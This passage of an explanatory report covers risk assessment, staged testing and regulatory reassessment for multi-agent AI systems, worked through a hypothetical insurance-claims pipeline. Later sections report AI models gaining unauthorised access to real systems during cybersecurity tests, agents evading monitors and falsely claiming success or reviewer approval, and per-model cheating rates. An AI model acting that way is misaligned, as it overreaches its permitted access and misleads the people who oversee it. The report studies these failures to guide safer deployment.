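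An insurer that takes claims from the public should therefore treat its intake channel as open from the start. It can ask suppliers to declare when they begin to use agents, and reassess the system after each declaration. It will also need contracts that specify what each firm must do.

### Factors for directing effort

Even a well-drawn boundary contains more than anyone can examine closely. IMDA lists ten factors for judging a use of agents, some of which came up earlier. Five affect the impact of a failure:

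- how much error the use can tolerate
- access to sensitive data
- access to external systems
- the scope of the agent's actions
- how easily someone can reverse them

The other five affect likelihood:

- the agent's autonomy
- the complexity of its task
- exposure to external systems
- reliance on an outside provider
- the complexity of the whole system

External systems appear in both lists because an agent can leak data to them and can take in an attack when it reads material from them.

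Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, uses three factors for a narrower purpose. Its September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, is about how much automated monitoring an agent needs while it runs. The first factor, stakes, is how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. The second, reversibility, is how easily someone can correct the failure. The third, affordances, is what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing and combining tools for itself or remembering things between sessions.

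The two lists largely overlap on what makes a failure serious. Both include sensitive data, and both bodies give payments, deleted data and sent messages as examples of actions that are hard to undo.

They differ more over likelihood. IMDA separates it from impact, but Partnership on AI's affordances cover both how much an agent can do and how likely it is to fail in a subtle or cascading way. For example, IMDA says persistent memory makes access to sensitive data more dangerous, while Partnership on AI treats it as an affordance that calls for more layers of monitoring. The insurer's shared file of customer notes would be a concern for both reasons.

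IMDA's list suits multi-agent systems better because it includes the complexity of the whole system, such as when agents hand work to one another. The insurer can use this factor to see that four connected agents are riskier than one, but not to decide which of the four to look at first.

### How Dayos scored its IT requests

Dayos used similar factors when it replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. Its three scoring questions covered severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Neither list of factors includes the third question, but it is worth adding because a plan that depends on human review is of little use if nobody has time to do it.

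The scores put each type of request into one of three risk tiers, which are unrelated to the governance tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the employee is satisfied, and close the request |
| 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | Check logs, find the probable cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
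| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos assessed types of request instead of giving the agent a single score, so the agent can have plenty of autonomy for some types of request and none for others. The insurer could likewise assess claims for cracked phone screens separately from injury claims. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the forbidden actions as safeguards improve.

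The agent itself judges how urgent and complex each request is, so the scheme's limits work only if it sorts requests correctly. Multi-agent systems share this weakness. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, access requests are in the most automated tier and permission changes are in the forbidden one, but granting access may require changing permissions. An assessor would need to test the sorting as carefully as the actions that follow it, including for the insurer's triage agent.

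The company, which supplied this account to IMDA, reports that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no figures for mistakes or wrongly sorted requests. The case shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not whether the scores were right.

### Guidance for agents that interact

The Berkeley profile is more explicit about interaction. According to PPC Land, the profile warns that combining capabilities can create threats that no single capability poses alone. It recommends comparing a multi-agent system with individual agents that work on separate parts of the same task.

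The insurer could do this with 1,000 past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It would first give each agent correct inputs and count its errors. If each of the four agents gets 2% wrong, their separate errors can account for at most 80 wrong claims, even if no two agents fail on the same claim. It would then run the claims through the connected system. If 110 come out wrong, at least 30 of those errors need another explanation, and the handoffs are the obvious place to look. A result below 80 would not rule out handoff problems, because the agents' separate errors may overlap or cancel out.

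Khoo and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. It starts from capabilities, the actions a system can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments. They analyze capabilities rather than tools because different tools often do the same job, and one tool can do many jobs. The framework's website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, distinguishes baseline risks, which every agent system has, from risks that come with a particular capability.

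An assessor scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The organisation sets a threshold for each score, and a risk that reaches both needs explicit controls. In an invented example, a research agent faces 38 risks. Ten reach both thresholds and lead to 17 controls.

The framework's draft list of risks has several entries for interacting agents, such as cascading errors, feedback loops, tampering with messages between agents, and giving a task to an agent unsuited to it. Khoo and colleagues make fixed formats for messages between agents a fundamental requirement. They recommend circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when failures start to spread, as a standard control.

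### The claims system, agent by agent

Suppose the insurer scores its agents for one harm, a wrong payment, and sets both thresholds at 3. It first considers only what each agent can do alone.

| Agent | Impact of its own actions | Likelihood of a fault | Impact its output can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Triage | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Assessment | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Payment | 4 | 1 | 4 |

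The intake agent reads strangers' documents and the payment agent moves money, so each scores high where the other scores low. If each agent is scored on its own actions, none reaches both thresholds, and the insurer would conclude that none needs explicit controls.

The last column corrects this by giving each agent the impact of the most serious action its output can reach. The intake agent now scores 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the highest combination in the system. Its impact is high because the payment agent acts on the record it fills in, although filling in a record looked harmless on its own. Triage and assessment now also meet both thresholds.

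Errors could get through at the handoffs between agents. The intake agent passes on a record without the original documents, so the triage agent cannot tell whether the amount is right. The triage agent then adds a category, and if simple claims get a lighter check, a claim wrongly categorized as simple may skip the check that would have caught a wrong amount. The assessment agent then passes an amount to the payment agent, and this handoff is the last chance to compare the claim with the policy before any money is paid.

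The payment agent also hands claims above $2,000 to a person for approval. This safeguard depends on the amount the intake agent reads from the invoice. If the intake agent misreads a $250 invoice as $25,000, a person will see the claim, but if it misreads the amount as $1,250, the claim will fall below the threshold and nobody will see it.

The insurer should therefore spend much of its testing time on the intake agent, using altered invoices, conflicting dates and documents with hidden instructions. OCBC, a Singapore bank, made a comparable choice for agents that draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from. According to the bank's account in IMDA's framework, people check the agents' assessment of the income documents before approving the final memo. An error in the documents is easier to spot at the first check than in a finished memo.

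### Do scoring tables help?

The scores above look more exact than they are. Another assessor might give the payment agent a 2 for likelihood, and nobody could prove either number right. The thresholds are also a matter of choice. In the research example, a risk needs an explicit control only if it scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would not need one. Assessors could leave out the insurer's one bad day a year, when a fault inflates every claim, for the same reason.

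Even the counts deserve some caution. Khoo and colleagues report that 48 risks apply to a second invented system, a coding agent, but their draft list contains only 46. The slip is minor and probably reflects a revision of the list. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

Their main argument for it is that a large organisation cannot carry out a detailed, custom assessment of every system for long, whereas standard tables let a central team compare many systems and pass the simple ones quickly. Filling in the tables still takes a lot of work. *ARCvisor* (2025) presents a tool that fills in the framework's assessments automatically, and describes manual assessments as slow, error-prone and hard to keep up to date. The tool's developers have an interest in that conclusion, but anyone who has to score dozens of risks for each system is likely to agree.

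Tables help sort systems but are a weaker basis for accepting a risk. When a path ends in a payment, the insurer can replace the scores with rough frequencies. Suppose one claim in 200, or five a day, includes an inflated invoice. The intake agent passes on 80% of these without a warning, and the assessment agent accepts half of those. The insurer then makes 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 wrong payments a day.

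These numbers are also guesses, but comparing them shows which guess matters most. If the assessment agent accepts between 40% and 60% of the inflated invoices it receives, the total stays between 1.6 and 2.4 a day. If the insurer doesn't know whether inflated invoices come with one claim in 20 or one in 2,000, the total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 a day. The insurer should therefore find out how common inflated invoices are before it refines anything else. Carefully checking 400 past claims would turn up about 20 inflated invoices at the higher rate and probably none at the lower.

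Risks from combinations of low-risk parts are harder to assess, and frequencies do not solve this problem. Khoo and colleagues identify risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities as a common kind of residual risk. An assessor can find some of these combinations by following each agent's output to its furthest effect, as in the claims table, but only along routes the assessor has thought to draw.

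Suppose a customer with $6,000 of damage files four claims for $1,500 each. Every claim has a genuine invoice, and all four agents process it correctly. Each payment is below the limit, so no person reviews any of them, and an assessor who scores one claim at a time will find nothing wrong. The insurer could catch this by adding up each customer's claims over a month, but only if someone has anticipated that customers might split their claims.

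PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile advises red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to concentrate on the multi-stage effects of agents interacting and not to test agents in isolation. The insurer could apply this by giving a few experienced claims handlers a copy of the system and a day to try to get $6,000 out of it without anyone's approval.

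## What can be settled before deployment?

If the claims handlers extract $6,000 from the test copy, the insurer learns that its system has a flaw, but if they fail, it learns only that a few people could not find one in a day. Someone must still decide whether the system may pay real claims.

### The sign-off problem

Conventional approval depends on assessors being able to list the activities they are approving. Reid and colleagues explain that assessors cannot do this for agents with a broad remit, which choose their own steps and may respond differently when given the same request twice. Risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they can neither describe nor guarantee, and many such systems never get past the trial stage.

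Organisations usually respond by narrowing the system until it fits the old procedure. Narrowing can still be worthwhile for a task made up of many similar decisions, but it rules out more open-ended work. The insurer's system is already narrow enough for an assessor to describe its four jobs on one page, but no assessor could list every way a claim might pass through four agents that each interpret the previous one's output.

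The assessors can approve limits instead. If the payment service rejects amounts above $2,000, they can be confident that the payment agent will never pay more than that at once, even though they cannot predict how it will treat every claim. An organisation can settle such limits almost completely before launch. Tests can indicate how the system is likely to behave within those limits, but they provide weaker evidence.

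### Choosing the task and the limits

Before building anything, an organisation can ask whether the task needs an agent. IMDA observes that fixed workflows serve some tasks better. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, adds that an organisation might simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. The insurer, for example, would need a good reason to use a language model for its payment agent, because ordinary software can pay an approved amount.

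The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This makes more sense as advice on where to start, because the same guidance explains how to add human approval to high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the claims system, which handles personal data and money. An insurer that starts with payments is clearly not following it on either reading.

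Limits are most reliable when software enforces them. An instruction such as "never pay more than $2,000" depends on the model following it, whereas a payment service can block any larger payment. Terminal 3, a company that supplied a case study to IMDA, takes this approach with an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits.

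A similar cap on the insurer's daily payments would reduce the damage on the one bad day a year when a fault inflates each of the 1,000 claims by $730. If the average correct payment is $600, the system normally pays out $600,000 a day. On the bad day it would pay $1,330 per claim, or $1.33 million in total. A cap of $700,000 would stop payments after about 526 claims and reduce the overpayment from $730,000 to about $384,000. The cap would work even if nobody knew what caused the fault, but it would also delay valid claims on an unusually busy day.

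The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which analysts can apply to a design before anyone builds it. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid, map what controls each action, and ask how the action could cause a loss if it happened too late, twice or not at all. For example, the assessment agent might send a payment instruction, receive no reply and send it again. Both instructions are correct, but the customer gets paid twice. The insurer could prevent this by giving each payment a unique number that the payment service accepts only once.

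### Testing the assembled system

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each exposing the organisation to more potential harm than the last. The first is a simulation, in which the real agents work in a simplified virtual setting. The second is a sandbox, an isolated environment that resembles the real one much more closely. The third is a pilot, which uses the system on a small scale with extra supervision, and the fourth is full deployment with monitoring. The agents should have the same models, prompts and tools in testing as at launch, because a small change in wording can greatly change how an agent behaves.

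Assessors should check how agents reach a result as well as the result itself. IMDA suggests checking whether agents follow the required procedure, choose the right tools in the right order and recover from errors. The assessment agent might arrive at the right amount for a claim without opening the policy. A test that compared only final amounts would count this as a success.

Tests for leaks between users need conversations as well as single questions because models become worse at withholding information as an interaction goes on, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. IMDA describes how Knovel, a consultancy, tested an internal agent system at the property company City Developments. Knovel used seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business. From accounts with restricted access, it held conversations that gradually approached forbidden information,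 such as a hotel's revenue. It then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

The handoffs need tests in which something goes wrong. In fault injection, testers deliberately damage a message or disable part of the system and observe whether the rest contains the problem, recovers from it or makes it worse. The insurer could try faults such as these:

| Fault that testers introduce | What should happen |
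|---|---|
| The intake agent's record has the wrong incident date | A check against the source document stops the claim |
| The triage agent never replies | The claim waits, and a person receives an alert |
| The policy database and the claim record disagree | The assessment agent refers the claim to a person |
| The payment service confirms a payment ten minutes late | The customer receives one payment |

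If testers put a wrong date into 200 records and 30 lead to a wrong decision, the insurer knows that the later stages catch that particular error 85% of the time. To learn how often the intake agent will make that error, the insurer needs to run ordinary claims through the system.

Some failures also take time to develop. A shared file of customer notes may be accurate on the first day but misleading after a month of repeated summarizing. In a simulation, the insurer could run a month of claims in a few hours and compare the notes with the original documents. However, the simulated customers would behave only as the testers had imagined, so the test would be better evidence of how the notes change than of how real customers behave.

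Red teams can look for serious failures that would seldom appear in a simulation of ordinary work. Reid and colleagues warn that a red team's purpose conflicts with the developers' wish to meet their deadline. They recommend that red teams either work independently of the developers or be rewarded for finding problems. The insurer's claims handlers should therefore not report to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

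### What do 300 clean tests prove?

Suppose the insurer runs 300 past claims through the finished system and it handles every one correctly. If the system's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A system that gets 1% of claims wrong would therefore still pass the test 4.9% of the time.

More generally, assessors can find the failure rate at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

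(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower, but we cannot tell that from the clean runs alone.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong claims this allows, at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a day |
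| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

Ten wrong claims a day could cost the insurer up to $20,000 a day if the agent paid each at its $2,000 limit. Lowering the limit to $500 for the first few weeks would reduce that maximum to $5,000 without further tests.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and represent the claims the system will receive. Running ten claims thirty times each gives 300 runs, but they mostly show how the system handles those ten claims. If the developers find three errors, fix them and run the same 300 claims again, the second result may be clean because they fitted the system to the test. They need new claims to measure the improvement.

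Assuming that claims are independent is an even bigger problem for the one bad day a year, because a single fault affects every claim that day, so the insurer has to count days instead of claims. After 30 clean days, the upper bound is 3/30, or 10% of days, which would allow about 36 bad days a year. Lowering the bound to one bad day a year would need 3 × 365 = 1,095 clean days, or three years of testing, so a daily payment cap is much more practical.

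Even a large, varied sample can become unrepresentative once the system is running. Reid and colleagues point out that agents adapt to their shared environment and to each other. People adapt too. Last year's claims do not include an AI browser that rewrites a rejected claim until it is approved, or a customer who has learned that claims under $2,000 avoid human review. So the bound, though accurate for last year's claimants, could be quite wrong for next year's.

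The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, and that many current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording. The insurer would not solve either problem by running more tests of the same kind.

Assessors can multiply the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, as Reid and colleagues suggest, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If the insurer applied a factor of three to its 1% bound, it would plan for 30 wrong claims a day. No formula provides the factor, so it reflects how much the assessors doubt the simulation, but using one is still better than treating the 1% as certain.

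### When a test causes harm

Assessors have good reason to make their tests realistic, but a realistic test environment may be connected to real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

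The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in released versions. None of these omissions would necessarily have caused harm alone, but together they left little to stop a model that made a bad decision.

The models made bad decisions. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model stopped by itself after realising the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

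In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed the first three incidents and treated them mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Any assessor who uses an agent's stated reasons as evidence could make the same mistake.

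Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this serious. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs, which made up the first three incidents, or roughly one run in 23,500. If failures were equally rare in ordinary testing, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the 3/*n* rule. This estimate is crude because the runs differed and the first search missed the fourth incident.

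When Anthropic recreated the relevant conditions, however, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. One well-chosen scenario can therefore be as informative as tens of thousands of ordinary runs, but testers have to think of it first. Two newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because their outputs described the setting as simulated, this time correctly.

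Correcting the connection would have prevented these four incidents but would not solve the whole problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

Each of the four incidents involved one model working alone, so they are not evidence about how agents interact. The insurer's sandbox could still fail in the same way, for example if somebody copied the live system's settings and left the real payment service connected. The insurer could check for this by trying to send a one-cent payment from the sandbox before running any test claims. If the money arrives, the sandbox is not isolated. The test agents should also have credentials that the real payment service does not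 accept.

### From a pilot to general use

A pilot uses real claims at a scale where the insurer can tolerate mistakes. Suppose the pilot handles 50 claims a day for 30 working days, or 1,500 in total, and a person checks every payment before it goes out. If the insurer estimated a failure rate of 0.5% from the sandbox tests, it should expect seven or eight errors. If the staff find 25, the sandbox tests were probably too easy. If they find none, the insurer should check whether the staff are really examining the payments, because a system with a 0.5% failure rate would complete fewer than one in a thousand such pilots without an error.

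Reid and colleagues advise organisations to investigate such discrepancies before moving to the next stage. They also warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems. If an experienced handler corrects a misread date without recording it, the payment is correct and the pilot looks successful. The insurer should therefore save the agents' original decisions and count errors before anyone corrects them. It could then run a second pilot in which the agents pay small claims by themselves and staff check every claim afterwards.

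Singapore's GovTech took a gradual approach with agents that help programmers write code. In a case study in the framework from IMDA, it describes introducing two products, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 after testing them for common failures and attacks. It added Claude Code in April 2026. The first phase had three restrictions:

- Only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, since it could train them more easily than developers across the whole government.
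- The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.
- The agents could work only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of access to data.

During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a procedure for connecting agents to approved tools, and a red team tested the new safeguards. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case study in May 2026. GovTech planned to admit developers at other agencies first, then outside contractors. GovTech staff would be the first to use the approved tools, starting with the design program Figma.

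The first phase revealed problems with network settings and showed that the agents were asking people for approval too often. GovTech responded by letting users run some commands in a sandbox without constant approval. A gradual rollout can therefore provide evidence for relaxing controls as well as tightening them. But GovTech reports no failure rates and does not say what result would have stopped the second phase, so the case is more useful as an example of how to organise a rollout than of how to evaluate its results.

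The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give similar advice for agents in general. They recommend starting with restricted access, increasing an agent's independence in steps, and using ongoing evaluation to decide whether to expand the system's scope or withdraw access. Until evaluation methods mature, they would put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

The agencies leave the thresholds to each organisation. For the insurer, reasonable conditions might be:

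| Move | Evidence that should permit it |
|---|---|
| Design to sandbox | Software enforces the payment limits, and a trial payment confirms that the sandbox cannot move real money |
| Sandbox to pilot | No injected fault produces a payment above the limits, the error rate on fresh claims is acceptable, and the red team has retested the flaws it found |
| Pilot to limited use | The pilot's error rate agrees with the sandbox results, and staff have practised stopping payments |
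| Limited to general use | The error rate stays stable as the number of claims rises and human checks decrease |

The insurer should decide what counts as acceptable before it sees the results. A team that has already announced a launch date can find reasons to accept a high error rate. For the same reason, each step should be small enough to reverse. If the insurer dismisses its claims handlers as soon as the pilot ends, it will struggle to return to human claims handling.

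Conditions like these matter only if failing them can stop a launch. A system that meets them may still have a serious problem, because the tests may have missed the circumstances that cause it, as Anthropic's tests did with Claude Mythos 5.

### Approving plans or extending trust

Neither limits nor staged tests fully solve the sign-off problem for an agent with a broad remit, because its next task may resemble nothing in the tests. Reid and colleagues raise two alternatives as open questions. An organisation could approve the agent's plans rather than the agent itself, or it could treat the agent like an apprentice and gather evidence of its fitness over time.

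Requiring approval of the agents' plans would give the assessor something specific to assess. For an unusual claim, the insurer's agents might propose to check the policy, request a surveyor's report and pay up to $1,500 if the report confirms the damage. A person could correct the plan before the agents acted on it. But at two minutes per plan, reviewing 1,000 claims a day would take more than 33 hours of work daily. The insurer could review plans only for the claims that matter most, and would need a reliable way to identify them.

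A good plan can also go wrong when the agents carry it out. In the burst pipe case, the plan to compare the incident date with the policy's start date was sensible, but the claim failed because two agents read the date differently. Software would have to check that each action stays within the approved plan, and somebody would still have to check the information the agents used.

Ant International, a payments company, has been trying a variation that avoids repeated reviews. In its case study for IMDA, users describe a goal in plain language and revise a proposed workflow with software. Once they confirm the workflow, the software turns it into code that can run many times, which works well for recurring tasks. This also makes the activity specific enough for a conventional assessment, so it is more an improved way to narrow an agent's scope than a way to approve a broad agent.

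The apprentice approach suits work that nobody can specify so fully. At first the agent would only make proposals. Later it could act with approval, and eventually handle familiar cases alone while staff checked a sample. The insurer could extend trust separately for each type of claim, so a good record with cracked phone screens would not allow the agents to settle injury claims. With 1,000 claims a day, evidence would accumulate much faster than it does for a human trainee.

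However, an agent's good record is weaker evidence than a human apprentice's, because a model update can make it less relevant overnight. An organisation may also run hundreds of copies of one agent, all sharing any flaw that the record has not yet revealed. Trust in an agent therefore needs to be easier to withdraw than trust in a colleague, and the insurer has to decide which changes should trigger a new review.

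Reid and colleagues object that the comparison with an apprentice fails on accountability, because nobody can penalize an agent. An apprentice who behaves well under supervision has reasons to continue afterwards, including a wage, a reputation and the possibility of dismissal. An agent has no such reasons. Its good record is evidence of how it behaved under the conditions in which people observed it, and those conditions change when supervision ends.

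The objection rules out treating the agent as a junior employee who takes on accountability along with the work, but it is weaker against using the apprentice approach to gather evidence, provided a person is accountable for each increase in the agent's freedom. If the insurer lets its agents pay storm claims without approval, the manager who allowed it should have to explain why 1,500 earlier claims were enough evidence, and should have the authority to require approval again.

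## When does a running system need to be assessed again?

The 1,500 claims in the insurer's pilot are evidence about the models, prompts and customers it had at the time. As these change, the evidence goes out of date. The insurer can reassess the system on fixed dates, after particular events, or when measurements of the running system change.

### Calendar, events and measurement

Reviews on fixed dates are easy to plan but slow to catch changes. If the insurer reviews its system once a year, a harmful change that arrives at a random moment goes unexamined for six months on average, while the agents handle about 182,500 claims. Annual reviews also take effort when a system has hardly changed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, has told community banks that they need not validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's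 *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. However, scheduled reviews can catch changes nobody reported and small changes that have added up.

Reviews triggered by events are faster, but someone has to notice the event, and some changes happen without anyone releasing an update. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines the "mis-evolution" of agents that expand their own memory and tools. For example, if the insurer's assessment agent keeps notes on past claims, it may be using quite different information after three months, even though no developer has changed it.

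Continuous measurement can detect a change whatever its cause. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. An organisation that waited for a model update before reassessing its system would have missed this behaviour.

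But measurement can miss failures that nobody has chosen to measure. The insurer can treat payments it later reverses as a reasonable sign of overpayment, but it has no such sign when a customer is wrongly refused and gives up. Measured rates also depend on the tool that detects the behaviour. NIST gives this warning about its own counts of cheating in agent tests, which it describes as detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model. If the insurer buys better monitoring software, it may record more failures even though the system is failing no more often than before.

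The three methods therefore work best together, and IMDA recommends continuous monitoring, defined change triggers and audits at regular intervals. The insurer could use measurement to find sudden problems, and use events to prompt reviews of changes it knows about. At its annual review, it could compare the running system with the log of approved changes to find unlogged changes, which did not trigger a review when they were made.

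### Singapore's triggers and depths of review

A change trigger is an event that requires the organisation to review its risk assessment. IMDA suggests four kinds:

| Kind of trigger | IMDA's examples | Possible example in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates, modified tools | The payment service changes how it confirms payments |
| Environmental | Shifts in the domain or business context | A flood brings in claims unlike those in the tests |
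| Performance | Anomalous behaviour, worse results | Staff overturn more of the agents' refusals |
| Regulatory | Changed compliance requirements | A new law requires reasons for every refusal |

IMDA also suggests three levels of review. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a model update or an adjustment to an agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment.

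Under the framework, the organisation decides what each review involves. For a light review, the insurer might rerun past claims automatically and have one person check the results. For a full review, it would repeat the tests of the assembled system, and the head of claims would then make a decision. For a new risk assessment, it would re-examine the harms and the system's boundary, and would hold back the change or restrict the system until the assessment was complete.

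The scheme's examples sort changes partly by the type of edit, which is a poor guide to the effect. Even a reworded prompt can greatly alter an agent's behaviour, and IMDA itself cautions that small modifications can cascade in a complex system. An OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) suggests a better basis. It would classify risk by the potential consequences, the amount of agency transferred and the degree of human oversight. By that standard, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

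### Why a new model is a material change

Agents that run on different models can behave very differently in the same role. Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes the results of its own safety tests in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

| Model | Runs in which Gray Swan found cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
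| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose the insurer switched its assessment agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money. The supplier would be the same and the explanations might be just as fluent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often in these scenarios. In a claims system, cheating could mean reporting that a claim matches the policy without opening the policy.

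Gray Swan did not test insurance claims, so the 62.8% figure does not predict the insurer's own error rate. But the results differed so much between models that tests of one model can't replace tests of another.

An update from one version to the next can matter a good deal, though it might matter less than the differences between the separate products in the table. In Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents, two newer models acted harmfully much less often than Claude Mythos 5, but an organisation would have had to test them to find this out.

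A replacement can also remove a safeguard elsewhere in the system. If the insurer had bought its checking agent from a second company to reduce shared errors, and then moved both agents to the same model, the checker would probably miss more of the other agent's mistakes.

### How rules define a large enough change

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system reaches the market or enters service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

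This definition has applied since February 2025, while the duties for high-risk systems apply later. The Act does not name agents, but it covers them because it defines AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy. However, its high-risk list covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a system that settles claims for burst pipes would probably fall outside that list.

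The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does more to reward planning. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can describe the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely effects on benefit and risk. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. The guidance would apply to an agent only if the agent were part of a medical device.

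The main guidance for US banks is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, replaced a framework that had governed banks' practices since 2011, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The revised guidance gives no threshold for revalidating a model. The timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose and method and how often and how much it changes. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and too fast-moving.

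This exclusion is unfortunate because parts of the guidance suit multi-agent systems well. It advises banks to assess risk both for each model and in aggregate, considering how models interact and whether they rely on common data or assumptions.

In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) pointed out. The OCC's later examiner framework, meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, partly fills this gap. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring and testing. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have also published questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

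Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They would therefore apply to an insurer in Singapore. The consultation draft required each firm to determine which changes were significant enough to need validation again, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*.

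None of these expectations applies yet. Those on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls in October 2028. The draft placed change management among the life-cycle controls (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

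| Rule or guidance | What reopens the assessment | Position in December 2026 | Covers agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | Definition applies; duties for high-risk systems have separate dates | Yes, in high-risk uses |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | In use | Only in medical devices |
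| US bank model guidance | No fixed threshold | In use, not enforceable | No |
| MAS guidelines | A change the firm judges significant, in the draft | Issued, not yet in effect | Yes |

The insurer could borrow the European and medical approach even where no law requires it. The first assessment would list the changes the insurer expects, with a test for each, and any change outside the list would reopen the assessment.

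### When AI companies assess their own systems

The companies that develop the models must also decide when to reassess them. Their safety frameworks address severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, so they cannot replace the insurer's own review. The frameworks also use different triggers, and the companies revise them often enough that the date of each version matters.

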